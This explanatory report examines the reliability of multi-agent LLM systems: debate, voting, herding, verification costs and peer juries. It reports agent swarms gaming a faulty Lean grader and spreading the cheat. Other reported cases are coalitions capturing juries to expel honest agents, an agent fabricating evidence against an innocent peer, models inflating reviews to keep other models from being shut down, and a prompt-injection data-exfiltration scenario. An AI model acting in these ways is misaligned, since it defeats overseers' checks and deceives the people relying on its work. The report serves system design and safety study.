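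Debates often end with a vote, so any gain in accuracy may come from the vote rather than the discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two effects separately in *Debate or Vote*. Across seven sets of questions, majority voting alone accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had attributed to debate. To explain this, they model each agent as having some probability of giving the right answer, which it shifts according to how many others give each answer. They prove that in this model the expected probability stays the same from round to round, so debates that move the group towards the right answer are balanced, on average, by others that move it away.

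Suppose six of ten agents are right before a discussion in which each adopts the answer of an agent chosen at random. Each then has a 60% chance of being right. If they keep copying until all agree, they will agree on a wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote before the discussion would have given the right answer.

This model leaves out the possibility that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion. Let a be the chance that the discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. Afterwards the share that are right is

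p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

which is higher than p only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). With 60% of the agents right, discussion has to correct a wrong agent more than 1.5 times as readily as it misleads a right one. With 90% right, the ratio has to exceed nine. Good agents therefore have less to gain from talking and more to lose, which fits the saturation that Kim and colleagues report. Choi, Zhu and Li likewise found that debate helped more when they changed it to favour corrections.

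In tests of small models, ordinary discussion mostly didn't favour corrections. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of hard questions, with ten copies of the same model debating for three rounds. For comparison, they had agents reconsider their own answers alone, and in another test they showed agents reasons from unrelated problems. Debate amplified errors instead of correcting them, and it often did worse than a single model working alone. The debates were unguided and the models small, so a structured debate among stronger models could turn out differently.

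Shehata and Li (2026) report a similar pattern in 12,804 runs on questions, conversations and software tasks. When most agents in a group came from the same model family, adding agents to check the reasoning made wrong answers more stable. They call this the "Inverse-Wisdom Law", though 36 experiments on three benchmarks are limited evidence for a law.

Kim and colleagues' results seem more favorable to debate, because discussing agents beat independent ones on most of their tasks. But only the discussing agents finished with a vote. The study had no group that voted without discussion, so it doesn't separate the benefit of discussion from that of voting. A designer can easily make this comparison by saving the answers that agents give before they see anyone else's. If a vote on those answers is as accurate as the result of the debate, the extra rounds waste money.

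### Herding in large groups

Agents can influence each other without exchanging arguments. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI agents. In the original experiment, people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The agents received the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

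For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's choices. In 16 other groups of 720 agents, the agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of these groups the most popular songs also came first in the list. Each group's counts started from zero and the groups could not see each other, so Hashemi and colleagues could check whether the same songs became the most popular in each group.

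When agents could see how many times others had chosen each song, small early leads often grew, and parallel groups of the same model often ended up with different hits. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among agents who chose independently. This held for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and for all 13 when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. Compared with people in the original experiment, the agents' choices moved about nine times as far from independent choices with the counts alone, and about four times as far with the ordered list. Human crowds tended to drift back towards the better songs over time, and the agents did so less.

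Models that reason before answering were less susceptible to herding. Under the ordered list, models without reasoning moved 3.2 times as far from independent choices, while GPT-5 came close to the human level. Herding generally weakened as models scored higher on a broad index of ability.

The comparison with people is rough because the people heard music and the agents read lyrics. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment measures influence, not error. But later agents were unlikely to read the lyrics of a song that nobody had picked early on. Similarly, agents that choose which files or hypotheses to examine based on others' recommendations may never examine the right one.

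ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment in which each agent saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. Most models drifted to the more popular option, although their instructions did not mention agreement. Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *Science Advances* and that two follow-up papers found agents conforming to incorrect answers as well. In the original experiment, more capable models kept larger groups in agreement, up to 1,000 agents or more, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that capable models herded less. Both findings can be true, because an agent with no other reason to prefer an option has only the majority to go by, while Hashemi's agents could judge the lyrics.

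A group may even settle on an option its members individually dislike. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study by Flint, Aiello and colleagues in which pairs of agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations converged on the word that agents on their own had disfavoured. The group size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The game rewarded agreement, so converging was not a mistake. Still, a designer who tests five agents can't assume that 50 will behave the same way.

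Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, prove for a simplified model that if agents attend to only a few of the messages they receive, the group is worth a limited number of independent opinions, however large it grows. Wider attention removes this limit only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of contacts. A group whose coordinator broadcasts its opinion to a hundred workers does not meet these conditions.

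### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* reported that nine AI adjudicators had read other AI systems' reviews of a research paper and unanimously recommended accepting it, although a conference had rejected it. When the adjudicators read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the conference.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested up to eight models from different families as reviewers of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single AI reviewer agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did. But eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers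 raised.

Discussion did not fix this. After reading each other's reviews, the models gave more similar scores, but Newsroom America reports that these scores agreed no better with human judgement. The nine adjudicators could not fix it either, because they all read the same reviews and may all miss a fatal flaw that none of the eight reviewers mentions. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

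That comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences used them to make the decisions that served as the standard. The decisions may also have been wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Some of the 11.2% may therefore be cases where the adjudicators were right. The correlation between the AI reviewers' errors has the same weakness, because an "error" here means a departure from human scores.

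Mueller and colleagues also tried six remedies, such as using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. Telling an agent to disagree gives it no new information on which to base a disagreement.

### When discussion helps

Discussion is most useful when agents hold different pieces of the evidence, as in the earlier example of the two connectors. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) confirms that honest agents can together establish facts that none could establish alone. But false evidence from a single agent that held a key piece did great damage, and honest agents kept repeating it after that agent left. Agents with no evidence of their own made the group less confident in the false answer but didn't lead it to the true one.

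Even honest groups don't recover all the information split among their members. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises experiments from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. When the important information was split among agents, the best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all of it. If everything fits in one context, giving it to one agent is therefore simpler and more accurate. Making the agents more sceptical did not solve the problem, because they then also dismissed correct objections.

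Discussion can also help agents divide a search. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and shared a forum. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. The comparison is uneven because about half of the group's finds were outside the directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone. An independent judge decided whether each flaw was real and new, so agreement on the forum could not make a false report count.

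This kind of outside check matters whenever agents talk to each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that consensus through persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence". When an agent changes its mind because four others disagree, the group loses an independent judgment and gains no evidence. If the agent is instead persuaded by a page number or a failed test that a colleague cites, the group can look at the page or run the test again.

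For factual questions, it seems best to collect the agents' answers separately, then let them discuss only the points on which they differ. They should share evidence before verdicts and, as *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends, distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated claims.

### Limiting agents on purpose

Hyland and colleagues argue that designers should often deliberately limit what an agent can see or do, though designers normally treat such limits as a drawback. They propose building capable systems out of many narrow agents instead of one powerful one. Each agent would have set rules for what it may observe, which tools it may call and what it has to report. People could then trace a failure to one agent and replace it without stopping the others.

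In their example, a single agent working as an office assistant is dangerous if it can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could contain instructions to send the files out. Splitting these powers among several agents prevents any one of them from doing this alone. The protection depends on what the agents may pass to each other. If the agent that reads web pages can forward any text to the agent that reads private files, the malicious instructions can still reach it.

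Hyland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the coordinator. If it needs full access to all information and tools to direct the others, the system again depends on one all-powerful agent. They therefore suggest coordinators that may only assign tasks, open rules for assigning them, or several independent coordinators that check each other. Decisions that affect safety would go to a person or a certified system.

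Hyland and colleagues accept that this design gives less general ability for the same amount of computing, but consider the trade-off worthwhile. They don't claim that it is the best design for every task. Much of their argument relies on comparisons with organisms, firms and markets, in which specialised parts achieve together what none could alone.

One objection is that splitting a task among narrow agents can make success much less likely. Splitting the Minecraft tasks cut success from 57% to 35% or less, even though those agents were not deliberately limited. When every step depends on the last, agents must either share so much information that they are no longer narrow, or share less and lose accuracy. Hyland and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a single agent may be better at such work.

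Another objection to limiting a coordinator to assigning tasks is that it can then no longer check the other agents' work. To catch a false revenue figure, for example, a coordinator has to compare it with other information it has. If it isn't allowed to do this, the group needs a separate checker with access to the evidence, which takes more computation and adds a handoff.

Kim and colleagues' tests with models of mixed ability give a first idea of how a weaker coordinator affects performance. On web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak coordinator scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. The OpenAI and Google groups lost accuracy when they mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator. Across a broader set of mixed groups with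 a coordinator, the average loss was 12.6 percentage points. The weak coordinators were older or smaller models with the usual access, so the tests don't show what happens when a strong model coordinates with restricted permissions, which is closer to what Hyland and colleagues propose.

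## When agents must police one another

The formulas for voting and checking assume that errors are accidents and that wrong work gets through only when a checker happens to miss it. But an agent can also exploit a checker's flaws by looking for wrong work that the checker will pass and then submitting more of the same kind. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a checker approves 1% of wrong work. If 100 agents each make an honest mistake, about one mistake gets through. If they each try a different trick instead, the chance that at least one trick works is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and if the agent that finds it shares it, all 100 can get wrong work approved. A second copy of the checker wouldn't help, because the same trick would fool both. Larger groups are also harder to police, since they have more members who might find a flaw.

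### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

This happened in an experiment at Google DeepMind, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, ranging from exercises to open conjectures. tbreak, a technology site, reports that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions and differed only in their assigned mathematical specialities. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions said the organisers would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

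The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a run in which the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found that the grader did not properly check whether a submission proved what the original statement meant. The fake proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good techniques learned how to cheat. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

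Only 14% of the agents cheated, 9% readily and 5% after first refusing. Another 24% objected, and the remaining 62% never noticed. Objectors outnumbered cheaters, but this made no difference because the grader alone decided what to accept, and 34 of the 71 accepted solutions were fake.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents that changed their minds had seen fakes enter the library without penalty, and that some concluded the warning was a bluff. The rules also favoured cheaters because each problem closed as soon as one agent solved it. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a fake.

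The objectors refused to cheat and also warned other agents. One audited the library and told three other agents that the proofs were fake. Another reproduced the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and filed a bug report. But nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues, as quoted by tbreak, call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

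They also argue that repairing graders is a race in which the cheaters have the advantage. This argument is less convincing for Lean than for most other work, because Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, already confirms that the original statement and its definitions are unchanged. Several of the agents suggested similar checks. Few other fields have a grader that designers could repair so thoroughly.

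### Why rejecting a cheat may not stop it

A better grader may not be enough once agents have seen a teammate cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass that test. Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

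Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This kept the bad code out of the results, but other agents could still see how to cheat from the record. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated themselves, although nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, so hiding rejected cheats would probably work better than labelling them.

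Warnings helped, especially early ones. In one experiment, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat was accepted. The objectors in DeepMind's experiment faced the harder situation, because the grader had accepted the fakes before anyone could warn about them.

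Repeating the warning also helped. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, a note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect, so a warning's position seems to matter as well as its content.

Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass every test, which probably made cheating more tempting than it is in ordinary work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

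### Giving agents the power to act

Google DeepMind tested a remedy in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026. The study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most of the agents ran on newer Gemini 4 models. In some conditions the group could retract fraudulent proofs and expel offenders, and juries decided the sanctions. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports results from more than 200 simulations in 37 conditions.

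Without these powers, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, about the same as the 34 of 71 in the first experiment, so newer models had evidently not solved the problem. Although nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another, those with the powers retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the runs tested, and they sanctioned no honest agent.

Retracting a fake proof removes it from the library, where other agents might copy it. Expelling the agent that submitted it prevents that agent from submitting more fakes, whether or not the punishment would have changed its behaviour.

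Dishonest agents can also abuse these powers. When a dishonest coalition made up about half of the group, it could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

### How a bloc captures a jury

Some simple arithmetic shows why half is a dangerous share. Suppose the system draws jurors at random from a large group, a majority decides, and dishonest jurors always vote together. These are the chances that dishonest agents control a jury:

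| Dishonest share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

As in Condorcet's theorem, larger juries are safer when most agents are honest and more dangerous when most are not. Even a dishonest bloc of 30% controls about one in six five-member juries, so it can expel some honest agents by making enough accusations.

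Each expulsion also changes the pool from which the next jury is drawn. If a bloc of 50 in a group of 100 expels ten honest agents and loses none of its own, its share rises to 56%, and its chance of controlling a jury of five rises from 50% to 60%. Honest agents can gain ground in the same way by expelling members of the bloc. When the two sides are nearly equal in size, the side that acts first therefore has an advantage, and a coordinated bloc will probably act faster than honest agents who have to investigate each case.

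Requiring a unanimous jury would make it much harder for a dishonest bloc to expel an honest agent, because even a bloc with half the group would fill all five seats only about 3% of the time. But one dishonest juror could then protect a guilty colleague, and a bloc with just 10% of the group would have at least one seat on 41% of juries.

A jury chosen from outside the working group avoids this problem, because the bloc gains no seats as it grows. This may be why the independent juries in DeepMind's study held out better. But this safeguard depends on the outsiders being honest, and agents may not resist a dishonest authority. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one organisation could serve as the central host and might cheat. It reports that no agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

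### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem, in which every message arrives but some generals are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. The earlier coordinated attack problem had assumed honest generals and unreliable messengers. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component can behave in any way at all, whether because of malice or a malfunction.

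In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

Three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they all act alike. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant B to attack, but lieutenant C tells B that the order was to retreat. Either C is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and B can't tell which. B has to attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander really did tell C to retreat, C has to retreat for the same reason, and two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

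A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true versions. If the commander sent conflicting orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, if messages carry no signatures, reaching agreement among n participants when f of them may be faulty requires

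n ≥ 3f + 1

A group of 100 agents can therefore tolerate at most 33 faulty ones. Digital signatures relax this limit, because C can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed. The limit still applies even with signatures if there is no known bound on how long messages take to arrive.

The theorem is about whether agents agree, not whether what they agree on is true. If every honest agent begins with the same wrong belief, a protocol of this kind will normally make them agree on it. In DeepMind's first experiment, the agents needed to know which of the proofs accepted by the grader were fake. They didn't need a protocol to agree on which proofs had been accepted, because they could all see the same library.

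A shared record may also explain why the juries in the second study were in danger when the bloc reached about one half rather than one third. If all agents see the same accusations, evidence and votes, a dishonest agent can't tell different colleagues different things. An honest majority is then enough to decide a case, provided its members can recognise fraud.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of faulty participants, but among language models that number can grow. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, for which the formula allows 85 faults. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents worked honestly. Each of the other 191 saw the code of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first spread, 30% of these 191 agents, or about 57, were cheating when the honest agents posted no warnings, compared with 12% when they did.

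Cheating on a test differs from lying to colleagues, so these agents did not necessarily have Byzantine faults. Still, a designer who counts the bad agents at the start may underestimate how many there will be later. Cheating doesn't always spread, since no agent cheated on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks.

### Juries without a reliable checker

DeepMind's agents worked on formal proofs, where an accusation is easy to test. One objector confirmed the flaw by compiling a small file, and any juror could have done the same. Lean can't check whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, but a juror can compare a disputed proof with the original statement and rerun it. This ease of testing probably helps explain why the agents expelled every offender and no honest agent.

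Juries that make even a few mistakes can expel as many honest agents as cheaters. Suppose 5 of 100 agents cheat, and the juries try everyone, convicting 95% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest agents. They expel about five of each. Accusing only agents against whom there is some evidence would lower the share of honest agents among those expelled, provided the evidence is real.

Agents may invent evidence. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents tried to identify saboteurs among themselves and vote them out. GPT-5 had technical problems and was rather quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. All the other agents joined DeepSeek in voting against GPT-5, which was innocent.

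Agents can also be too lenient. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who found models inflating their reviews of other agents when a poor review might have led to a shutdown. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics blame the experiment's setup. If the effect is real, a jury of agents might convict more readily when the penalty is a retracted proof than when it is expulsion.

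A group of agents may have the power to expel a member but not use it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that share a limited resource and can vote on rules for using it. The agents made 2,171 proposals and enacted 531. They often proposed excluding a member but almost never did so, and as a result they failed to pass rules in time to save the resource.

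Punishment may not change the offender's behaviour either. In the society simulated in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a sanction had no observable effect on the agent that received it, and offenders went on to target the agents who had reported them. The study used a single model, and the main offender may have been unusually hard to deter because its instructions had prompted it to break the rules.

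There are also general reasons to expect deterrence to be weak. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that agents often keep no memory between tasks, so they can't learn from a past punishment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy or replace an agent. Expelling an agent still stops it from doing further damage, but a replacement with the same model and instructions may cheat too.

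Most work is more like scientific peer review than like proving theorems in Lean, because no program can settle its disputes. In such fields, a jury of agents could expel honest members and no one could prove the mistake.

In these fields, it seems safer to let agents suspend disputed work, which others can restore later, and to leave expulsion to a person who has seen the evidence on both sides. That person has to respond quickly, because the cheating in DeepMind's first experiment used up the remaining problems in 27 minutes.

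## How much checking to pay for, and how to measure whether it helped

Having a person examine every disputed case is expensive, and even an automatic check costs money each time it runs. Whether another check is worth paying for depends mainly on how many errors the earlier ones missed.

### The value of one more check

Let e be the chance that a piece of work still contains an error, d the chance that the check catches such an error, and L the loss that catching it avoids. Running the check costs c. The check also rejects a share r of correct work, and each false reject costs F in extra review or repeated work. The check pays for itself if

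e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × r × F

Suppose a group of agents processes invoices and gets 4% of them wrong, at a loss of $500 each. A check catches 70% of the errors, and staff then correct them. It costs 50 cents to run, and it rejects 4% of the correct invoices, each of which takes $50 of staff time to clear. The right-hand side comes to about $2.50 per invoice, mostly because of the false rejects. If further checks have the same error rates and err independently, their value falls quickly:

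| Check | Invoices still wrong before it | Saving per invoice | Cost per invoice | Share of its rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | $14.00 | about $2.50 | 42% |
| Second | 1.2% | $4.20 | about $2.50 | 18% |
| Third | 0.36% | $1.26 | about $2.50 | 6% |

The first two checks save more than they cost, but the third does not. At these prices, a check is worth running only while more than about one invoice in 140 is still wrong.

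A second check costs $2.50 and pays for itself only if it catches at least 42% of the errors the first check missed. If it misses the same errors as the first, it saves nothing. Its overall catch rate doesn't show what share of the first check's misses it catches, because a check that catches 70% of all errors might catch all of those misses or none of them.

When a rejection triggers a new attempt instead of staff review, F is the cost of that attempt and its checks. If the system retries until an attempt passes, a checker that passes only half of all attempts doubles the cost, according to the formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026).

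The same comparison helps a designer choose between a cheaper check and a stronger one. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) weigh the extra cost of the stronger check against the loss, the chance of an error and the extra share of errors caught. In their model, agents work in a chain, and each may pass on an error it received or make a new one. If each agent makes a new error 10% of the time and nobody checks, the output is wrong 93% of the time after 25 steps. If every agent's input goes through a check that catches 60% of errors, the chance of a wrong output stays below 16% however long the chain is. Even perfect checks of the inputs would leave it at 10%, because the last agent can make an error after the last check. These results come from formulas and simulations, so they don't measure how often real agents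 fail.

It makes sense to run cheap checks first so that the expensive ones have fewer errors left to find. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) found that ordinary program checks, which needed no model calls, made eight of nine corrections, though nine is a small sample. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, estimates that a model's check costs roughly a hundred times as much as a rule-based tool's. Checkers that work as agents cost another two to five times as much without a proportional gain. *HALLMARK* concludes that checking citations with a model is worthwhile only where bad ones are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

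*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared common checking methods such as debate, self-review and a separate AI judge. Some made a step cost up to 53 times as much as it would unchecked. More expensive methods were not consistently more accurate, and checking sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Three models reading hazard codes

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, measured the effect of adding two agents to a working system. The system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and saves it as images. An agent then reads the hazard codes, which stand for official warnings, from those images. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes on the agency's list.

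The researchers gave the reading job to three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind that firms run on their own computers. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. A program then kept every code that at least two models had reported, which is a form of triple modular redundancy. No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single code. The other seven substances had two or more codes each and were harder:

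| Reader | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Vote among the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it did much better than the average model, which failed about 18% of the time. But GPT-5-mini alone made no mistakes and needed a third as many calls, so the vote wasn't clearly better than using the best model, though it did protect the system from the weakest one.

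The vote's only failure came from its rule for missing answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer for acetone, so the program required the two remaining models to agree. Qwen left out a code that GPT-5-mini had read correctly, so the program dropped that code.

### When the vote itself can fail

To include failures of this kind, Tunctürk and colleagues write the chance that the whole system fails as

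θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

Here θ_V is the chance that the combining step fails, for example because the program misreads an answer. Φ is the chance that at least two of the three agents fail, and is unrelated to the correlation φ. Adding agents can reduce Φ but does not change θ_V, so the system's failure rate cannot fall below θ_V.

GPT-5-mini never failed on the harder substances, so two agents could fail together only when Gemini and Qwen both failed. If their errors were independent, this would happen in 4.3% of runs (0.101 × 0.429). The system would also fail 4.3% of the time if the combining step never failed. If the combining step failed 5% of the time, the system would fail 9.1% of the time, only slightly less often than Gemini alone (10.1%).

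If the models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three of the 70 runs, but this never happened. That suggests their errors offset each other, but the evidence is weak because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's came from three. There was a four in seven chance that the two models would fail on different substances by luck alone.

The formula also needs an estimate of how often a single cause makes all three agents fail at once. Tunctürk and colleagues call the share of the best agent's failures that come from such a cause the common-cause fraction, γ. If three agents each fail 10% of the time, a majority vote fails 2.8% of the time when γ is zero and 4.1% when γ is a quarter. When γ is 1, the vote fails 10% of the time, so the two extra agents add nothing. In the hazard-code study γ made little difference, because the best agent hardly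 ever failed. However, all three models read the same saved page. If an earlier agent had saved the wrong page, no vote among the three models could have corrected the mistake.

### Weighting by expected use

A system's failure rate in service also depends on which tasks people give it. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of easy and hard tasks, and θ₁ and θ₂ the failure rates on each, then the overall rate is

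p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂

Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80% of requests would concern substances with several codes. By the raw counts, Qwen would then fail 34% of the time. With the same test results, it would fail 9% of the time if only 20% of requests concerned such substances. A firm could estimate this share from its own request log, but it would first need a way to recognise these substances before anyone knows their codes.

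The 70 runs cover only seven substances. If the runs were independent, no failures in 70 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is at most about 4%. With seven independent cases, the limit would be about 35%. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the plausible ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped, so the study doesn't show which is more reliable. The codes are also public, so the models may have reproduced some of them from training data instead of reading the page.

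### Close votes and unanimous ones

A designer who can't check everything has to choose where checks will help most. When a check counts as one vote among several, it can change the decision only if the vote is close. With seven voters, replacing one vote can reverse a 4–3 decision, but it can at most narrow a 5–2 decision to 4–3. MAKER's voting rule also directs more effort to close votes, since it stops early when replies agree and keeps asking when they don't.

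In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tested this with seven AI judges that decided whether each of 3,241 programs was correct. When the vote was 4–3, a fifth of the available tests were run on the program, and the result replaced one majority vote. This happened for 16.2% of the programs and raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Running the same number of checks on randomly chosen programs raised it only to 82.7%. The effective number of votes would not have revealed this benefit, because it averages over all the programs, including those where one vote cannot change the result. It stayed at about 2.6 when the tests took one judge's place.

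The best judge alone was right 87.2% of the time, though, and the tests alone 87.6%. A test run took about a twentieth of a second, while one judge's reply took almost six seconds. A designer free to choose would therefore drop the panel, and Shu recommends the method only where some rule requires a panel. The tests had an unusual advantage, however, because they were part of the full set that defined a correct program and so never rejected a correct one.

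Of the panel's 569 wrong decisions, 370 had margins of three votes or more, so the check could not have corrected them. Those errors require a check that can overrule the panel, and close votes are not always the best place to use such a check.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents that vote, each normally wrong 20% of the time. In one case in ten, they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A checker that errs 2% of the time can overrule about a quarter of the decisions.

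| How often agents are wrong when the evidence is bad | Errors after checking close votes | Errors after checking at random | Errors after checking where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, bad evidence misleads nearly everyone, so 24% of unanimous decisions are wrong and the best policy is to check those first. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed, so real panels can have this problem, perhaps in a milder form. The model assumes that the checker doesn't share the bad evidence. A designer can learn which situation applies by having people review a sample of decisions at every vote margin, including unanimous ones.

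### Where errors enter long tasks

In a long task, an error often starts well before anyone can see it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of agents working at the command line. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Around step 12, the typical run passed the point after which no agent recovered, and it first showed outward signs of trouble around step 16. A check triggered by an error message will therefore usually come too late. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the step numbers may differ for newer models.

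Faults also tended to start early in the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, with the median fault entering 18% of the way through. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had left unused could have addressed 74% of the faults, and a written agreement at the start on what the task required could have addressed 67%. These figures are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

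Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. A check avoids the loss L in the cost rule only if somebody then corrects the error. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agents would have followed the same faulty plan again from there.

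Ro and colleagues deliberately inserted faults at different steps of a task and measured the damage to the final result. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could repair them. Faults in the first step did the next most harm, and steps that combined several earlier results were also vulnerable. These results are compatible with the studies of failed runs, which show where errors begin rather than how much harm they do. The value of a check depends on both, so a designer who can run only two checks should probably put one after the plan and the other on the finished result. With the same budget, Ro and colleagues' own placement of checks gave higher accuracy than random or even spacing, though their agents ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters.

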